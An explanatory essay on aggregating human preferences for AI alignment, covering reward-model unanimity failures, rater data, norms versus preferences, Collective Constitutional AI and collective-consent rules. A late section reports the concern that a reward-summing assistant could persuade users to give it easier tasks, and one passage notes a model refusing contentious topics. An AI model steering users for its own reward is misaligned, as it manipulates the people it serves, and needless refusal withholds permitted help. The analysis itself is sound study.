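All three raters prefer the improved answer to the basic one, but it gets a lower score because of how they voted on the longer answers. Raters split two to one on every pair that includes a longer answer, however far apart the two answers are. To match these votes, the score has to rise by about 0.50 from the basic answer to the long one, but only by about 0.38 from the long one to the very long one. Both steps lose 2 units of brevity, while the first adds 1 unit of detail and the second adds 2. Since the score rises less in the step that adds more detail, the best fit gives detail a weight of about −0.11. It gives brevity a weight of about −0.30 to account for the majority's choices. Because both weights are negative, the improved answer loses points for being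 briefer and more detailed.

Ranking this pair wrongly barely worsens the fit because the two answers are nearly identical. The error in the table is just as small, but the weights also apply to answers that nobody has compared. A new answer with one more unit of both detail and brevity than the basic answer would score 0.42 below it, although all three raters would prefer the new answer.

A more flexible formula doesn't guarantee unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have suitable limits. Their counterexamples need more answers as the formula becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 answers, or 4 for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and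 to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. All of these results show that violations are possible, but they don't show how often violations occur in real data.

Ge and colleagues restore unanimity by replacing the fitting method. Their rule builds a ranking from majority contests but considers only rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The unanimity requirement has to be explicit because they prove that no such rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair.

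Hollender and Kraiczy keep the fitting method and change the data. They describe each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. If these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a weighted sum of features fitted to the comparisons respects unanimity, even about answers outside the data, as long as at least two raters have different tastes. To see why, suppose all the raters favor some direction but the fitted weights don't give it a positive score. Rotating the weights towards that direction can bring them closer to every rater's own weights, which lowers the loss for each rater, so the original weights weren't the best fit.

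In the example with detail and brevity, nearly all the differences point towards more detail and less brevity, so the developer would need to collect comparisons in which both features rise together. Rescaling every difference to the same length is easier than covering all directions evenly, which may be hard when a model describes answers with thousands of features.

Thousands of raters rarely all agree, so a developer might not worry about these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer can easily be better than another on all three, and a reward model that still scores the better answer lower is hard to defend.

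### Recovering average utility

The standard method fits scores to predict the probability of each pick accurately. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues instead fits scores to predict as many picks as possible correctly, so for a single pair it gives the majority's choice the higher score.

The sign estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if raters' tastes vary symmetrically around the average, so that for every rater who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. When two answers have equal average utility, these deviations cancel and each answer wins half the time. Raising one answer's average raises its win rate, so an answer wins more than half its comparisons with another exactly when its average utility is higher. Tastes are not symmetric when 30% of raters gain 5 and 70% lose 1, so the sign estimator also scores y′ higher in that case.

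Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated raters, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini predicted how likely each rater was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers derived each rater's feature weights from these probabilities, so they knew the true average weights and could compare the estimates with them.

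| Method | Angle between estimated and true average weights | Pairs ranked differently from the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 63° | about 12–13% |
| Sign estimator | 41° | about 8% |

The simulated tastes weren't symmetric, so the method helped even outside the conditions of the theorem. It also did better than the grouping method from MaxMin-RLHF, whether that used two, three or five groups. But 41 degrees is a large error, and simulated raters may disagree in simpler ways than people do. The guaranteed upper limit on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many.

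In the example with detail and brevity, the sign estimator would rank the improved answer above the basic one, because a model that counts only detail agrees with the majority on every pair. In other cases, a restricted formula may have to get a unanimous pair wrong to predict more picks correctly elsewhere.

A developer can also ask each rater more than one question. Suppose each rater compares y and y′ twice, and the second pick doesn't depend on the first. If 30% gain 5 and 70% lose 1, about 35% of raters pick y both times. If everyone loses 0.055, only 24% do. One comparison per rater could not distinguish these two populations. Real raters may remember their first pick, so it is safer to ask about different pairs.

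*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models each rater's tastes as a list of feature weights and shows that one comparison per rater identifies the average list but not how widely raters differ around it. Two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of tastes, and the number of raters needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the precision required. The developer can then pursue any objective that depends on that distribution, including Nash welfare.

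The paper's result for one comparison doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues, because it assumes that every rater's weight vector has the same magnitude. That rules out a minority that cares five times as much as the majority. Like rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, this assumption sets by convention how much each rater counts.

Once a developer has estimated each person's preferences, it can set each person's weight explicitly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes this and cites Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for using a weighted sum. The paper summarises a model by its impact, a list of numbers for how much the model's choices in use tend to increase or reduce each feature. A person's gain from the model is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives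 the feature. Total welfare is then a weighted sum of people's gains, which a developer can maximise while limiting the harm to any person or group. These utilities also come from picks, so the theorem supports the sum only if the utilities match people's choices among lotteries.

### Which Pareto principle the data could satisfy

The unanimity results for reward models concern single answers, but training ranks policies, which are lotteries over answers. Even free scores can rank one policy above another that every rater prefers. Suppose that, for the raters who split 60% to 40%, a policy gives plain advice 55% of the time and the referral 45% of the time. Its average score is about 0.03, so the reward model ranks it above always giving the mixed answer, which scores 0. Yet every rater prefers the mixed answer. Raters with Ana's tastes value it at 0.6 and the policy at 0.55, and raters with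 Ben's tastes value it at 0.9 and the policy at 0.45.

In Harsanyi's formula, the scores 0.27, 0 and −0.27 equal 0.43 times Ana's utility minus 0.11 times Ben's, minus a constant of 0.16. The fit wrongly gives Ben's side a negative weight, although 40% of the raters are on it. The data could not rule this out, because the raters never said how close the mixed answer was to their favourite.

A model with free scores achieves the more modest aim of respecting unanimity about single answers. But each rater relies on their own beliefs about what will happen to the user, so when everyone picks the same answer, the agreement is ex ante and may be spurious. This inference combines the results on reward models with the theorems about beliefs. It would also explain why a reward model can respect such agreements when a planner with a single set of beliefs can't. The reward model scores each answer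 as a whole instead of deriving the score from the answer's possible outcomes, so it doesn't have to satisfy statewise dominance.

Two comparisons per rater wouldn't separate beliefs from tastes, because each preference would still depend on what the rater expects to happen. The win rates behind Borda scores and maximal lotteries also mix the two. If 60% of raters pick an answer because they are wrong about a medical fact, training will make that answer more common, just as it would if they liked its tone.

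Each of the Pareto principles discussed so far would need different data from raters. This is also an inference from how the principles are defined.

| The planner respects unanimity about | What raters would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Finished answers | Comparisons of answers |
| Policies | Comparisons of lotteries over answers |
| Outcomes only | Comparisons of described outcomes |
| Answers, where tastes agree | Comparisons of answers, and of outcomes and lotteries over them |
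| Answers, where probabilities agree | Comparisons of answers, and each rater's probabilities |

Standard training collects only the data in the first row. A developer could collect some of the rest by asking a small sample of raters about their expectations and about outcomes. If nearly everyone in the sample expects the same results, the developer has some reason to treat the remaining disagreements as differences in taste. If expectations vary widely, collecting more comparisons won't help, and the developer would do better to find out which expectations are correct.

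## Whether preferences are the right thing to aggregate

Every rule described so far computes the alignment target from people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should instead follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these norms. Preferences would then serve only as evidence about people's values.

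### Values and rationality

The argument starts from the idea that people form preferences by judging each option by several values and weighing those values against one another. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to weigh freedom against security, in which case she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good.

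Such a gap differs from a tie. A slightly higher salary abroad would break a tie, but with a gap she may still prefer neither country. A reward model can't represent this difference. If she picks each country half the time, the model gives both the same score, and a slightly higher salary abroad is then enough for an AI to steer her there.

An aggregationist can reply that utilities can still be added when there are gaps in people's preferences. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon gave each undecided person a set of utility functions and still derived weighted sums. But a preference also leaves out the reason behind it, which affects how it extends to new cases. If Ana likes plain advice because it is quick, she may also like a quick referral, but she may not if she likes plain advice because it leaves the decision to her. A developer could ask for her reasons and still aggregate the preferences they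 predict, so this part of the argument is a stronger reason to collect better data than to give up aggregation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. The usual argument for this requirement is that an agent that can't rank some options against each other can make a series of trades that ends in a certain loss, like the planner that swapped a referral for plain advice and then for a slower referral. They cite work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen on a rule that prevents this, under which an agent never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. With this rule, the planner would keep the plain advice and refuse the slower referral.

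The rule supports incomplete rankings, but these are compatible with weighted sums, so a critic who rejects weighted sums must also reject another of Harsanyi's premises. Leaving some options unranked also doesn't settle what an AI should do when Ana and Ben want different things.

### Norms for a role

Finally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers usually ask raters how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, so a rater judges how well it meets a standard and may not be reporting what she wants for herself. They conclude that training already aligns models with norms for a role, although developers describe it as alignment with preferences.

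On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the user's values, which may differ from an immediate request, and it may refuse to help harm others. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this ideal can also justify honesty when nobody would mind being deceived.

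In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment", Tan Zhi-Xuan and coauthors propose that AI systems affecting many people follow norms that all the stakeholders could accept. They doubt that any developer has an incentive to build an AI that impartially serves humanity's combined preferences, and they think computing what such an AI should do would be intractable. Norms are easier to learn and debate, and the coauthors expect people to agree on them more readily than on a scale for ranking every outcome.

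But Ana may think a good assistant gives plain advice, while Ben thinks a good assistant refers people to a doctor. They would then disagree about the norm rather than the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They suggest using norms people would hypothetically agree on, and letting people run separate systems when those systems have little effect on others. Where the effects are serious, they hope negotiation will at least produce minimal safety standards.

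Working out a hypothetical agreement requires a model of what each side would accept. A bargaining model turns people's preferences and fallback positions into an outcome, so it is an aggregation rule. When Ana and Ben bargained over settings x, y and z, changing the fallback changed the outcome. A contractualist can instead look for norms that nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining power. This keeps Ana from exploiting a strong fallback, but someone has to decide which objections are reasonable.

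Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't oppose all aggregation. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders get a veto, which is also a rule for combining judgements. Their stronger point is that the rule should depend on the question, because a majority's enjoyment is poor evidence about whether copying is acceptable.

### Preferences about other people's answers

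The conflict between the prude and the libertine is an example of Sen's liberal paradox. As stated in *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the paradox is that no rule can accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity and give each person the final say over at least one pair of personal options. The paradox can also arise among users of an assistant.

Suppose the assistant can include figures on how often headaches turn out to be tumours. Ana would most like nobody to see them, but she would rather see them herself than have Ben see them, because she thinks he worries too much. Ben would most like Ana to see them, because he thinks she is careless about her health, and he would rather see them himself than have nobody see them.

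| Who sees the figures | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Ana | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Only Ben | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ana doesn't want to read the figures, but Ben does. "Nobody reads them" and "only Ana reads them" differ only in what Ana reads, so if that is her decision, "nobody" must rank above "only Ana". Likewise, if Ben decides what he reads, "only Ben" must rank above "nobody". But both people prefer "only Ana" to "only Ben", so the Pareto principle ranks "only Ana" above "only Ben", which completes a cycle. A planner that adds utilities avoids the cycle by showing the figures to Ana and withholding them from Ben, overriding what each wants for their own reading.

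Ana and Ben could agree to this arrangement, and their consent would make it easier to defend. But most people with views about an assistant's answers never make such a deal with the user. Suppose an answer would raise Ben's utility by 1, while knowing that the assistant gives such answers would lower the utility of each of 1,000 strangers by 0.002. The strangers' total loss would be 2, so a planner that adds utilities would refuse to give Ben the answer.

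A developer could count only preferences about a person's own well-being, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences. Ben would then get his answer. But if he asks where his former partner now lives, the partner's objection should count, because the answer could put the partner in danger. The assistant therefore needs a way to separate private matters from shared ones, and adding up preferences doesn't provide it.

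### Malicious, mistaken and manufactured preferences

If Ana gains 1 unit of utility from a message that humiliates Ben, and Ben loses 0.6, adding their utilities favours sending the message. Harsanyi himself later wanted to exclude preferences based on malice, envy and sadism. Excluding them makes the planner's objective depend on a judgement about people's motives as well as on what they prefer. It also gives up the Pareto principle for people's actual preferences, since the planner may ignore something that one person wants and nobody else minds.

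Preferences based on factual mistakes are easier to handle, because a planner can combine people's tastes with more accurate beliefs. That doesn't help when the AI has changed the tastes themselves. Suppose Ana initially values an evening with a friend at 0.7 and an evening talking to an AI companion at 0.5. After a year with the companion, she values them at 0.4 and 0.9. Even if neither set of preferences rests on a factual mistake, an evening with the companion leaves her 0.2 worse off than one with her friend by her original preferences, and 0.5 better off by her new ones.

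A planner could combine Ana's earlier and later preferences, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each period of her life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no obvious way to separate legitimate changes of values from illegitimate ones. They also warn that an assistant that adds up its rewards across tasks has an incentive to persuade users to give it easier tasks. To prevent this, they propose that the assistant compare only futures in which users give the same instructions at the same times. It would then have no preference about which instructions it gets, though it is unclear how to build this into a large system.

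Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that the preferences people show in conversations with language models differ from those they stated in an earlier survey. They prefer to align AI with explicit axioms, because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. But plausible principles can conflict. Zuber's theorem shows that someone who accepts both unanimity and statewise dominance may have to give one up, and people may disagree about which.

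### Voting on principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles, then learns from the revisions. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to supply the principles.

For "Collective Constitutional AI", researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers started with 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Removing duplicates and unsuitable statements left 275.

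A standard clustering method divided the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by

(share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

and took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

The process required more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' estimated agreement shares, and the cut-off was 0.723. Neither share can exceed 1, so a selected statement needed the estimated agreement of at least 72.3% of each group. If group A contained 65% of participants, a statement accepted by 99% of A and 50% of B would have 82% support overall but score only 0.495. The cut-off does not protect a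 minority that is too small or scattered to form its own group.

The score has the same form as Nash welfare, with groups as the parties, so it depends on how the researchers draw the groups. A statement with 90% agreement in group A and 80% in group B scores 0.72, while one with 75% and 95% scores 0.71. If the clustering had split B into two groups with identical views, B's agreement rate would have been multiplied in twice. The scores would then have been 0.58 and 0.68, which reverses the ranking.

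Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) still described adherence to specific principles as uninvestigated. The results therefore show that public input can produce a capable model, but they are only indirect evidence that the model behaves as people voted for it to.

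The median statement scored 0.70, which gives some support to the idea that people can agree on principles. But Ana and Ben would both vote for "The AI should list warning signs" while expecting opposite effects on visits to doctors. Voting on principles can therefore produce spurious unanimity too. Voting also leaves conflicts between principles unresolved. If one principle favours frankness and another reassurance, the training process determines which prevails in a given answer.

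### Consent to what an AI may do

People could decide which answers or actions an AI may choose from, instead of voting on principles. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules for this kind of collective consent. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. The rule can then permit all, some or none of them.

The simplest rule permits every option that a fixed share of people accept. It treats scattered objections the same as those of a minority that would be seriously harmed. Dong and colleagues therefore let a group block an option if everyone in the group finds it unacceptable and

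(size of the group) / (number who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that everyone in the group prefers to it)

Suppose 100 people consider ten possible answers, and 70 of them accept a particular one. The other 30 reject it and all prefer the same six alternatives to it. They can block it, because 30/70 (about 0.43) is greater than 1 − 6/10 (0.4). If they agreed on only five better alternatives, they could not. A majority that rejects an answer can always block it, because the ratio of people who reject it to people who accept it is then greater than 1.

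Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold permitted an answer that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, a rule based only on minority vetoes permitted an answer without majority support. The combined rule avoided both failures, as their theorem guarantees. The tests assumed that people reported their views honestly, although a minority could gain power by exaggerating how much its members agree.

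One possible rule removes every answer that anyone rejects, whenever some other answer is acceptable to all. This makes sense if the aim is to find the safest choice, but it may be too strict for deciding what an assistant is allowed to do. If everyone tolerates a bland referral, the rule would exclude plain advice that 99 people in 100 accept.

Habib and colleagues show that when no answer is acceptable to everyone, choosing at random between groups' favourites can leave every group dissatisfied. Suppose each group values its own favourite at 1 and the others at 0.1, and requires an average of at least 0.4. Giving each favourite an equal chance works for three groups, who get exactly 0.4 each, but with four groups each gets only 0.325. Always choosing one group's favourite would satisfy that group, so the equal chances, as well as the disagreement, cause all four to be dissatisfied.

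Disagreement has opposite effects in Collective Constitutional AI and collective consent. In Collective Constitutional AI, a principle that divides the groups is left out of the constitution, so the model is free on that subject unless another principle applies. Under collective consent, the AI may not choose an option that too many people reject. A developer worried about serious harm has reason to prefer ruling out disputed options by default, while one worried about needless refusals may prefer leaving the model free.

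### Claims and the remaining need for a rule

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to justify moral outputs on which reasonable people disagree. In their view, these methods provide neither good enough evidence that an output is right nor political legitimacy.

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) offers an alternative view of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. It argues that following users' intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, gives an AI too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that these standards have the wrong kind of justification. It proposes that an AI should instead follow principles that come from a fair process, can be publicly justified and vary with the context.

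A claim, unlike a preference, is something a person is owed. Ben's former partner has a claim not to be put in danger, while a stranger who merely dislikes frank medical answers may have no claim to stop Ben from getting one. The assistant therefore has a reason to treat their objections differently, even if the stranger's preference is stronger.

Claims can still conflict. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If Ana's claim to an indivisible prize is twice as strong as Ben's, a lottery could give her a two-thirds chance and him a one-third chance. A planner that maximised the total strength of satisfied claims would always give her the prize. Someone has to measure the strength of each claim and choose between these two methods.

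| Proposal | Where people may still disagree | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Norms for a role | Which norms to adopt and how to apply them | Negotiation, a model of bargaining or a veto |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which principles to include | The product of the groups' agreement |
| | Which principle prevails in a given case | The training process, or explicit priorities |
| Collective consent | Which options to permit | An approval threshold with minority vetoes |
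| | Which permitted option to choose | The user, or another aggregation rule |
| Fair treatment of claims | How strong each claim is and how to balance them | A fair process, which needs its own decision rule |

Letting the user choose among permitted answers removes the need for an aggregation rule at that stage. If plain advice and a referral are both permitted, Ana can have the advice and Ben can have the referral. But joint decisions, such as where a family goes on holiday, still need an aggregation rule.
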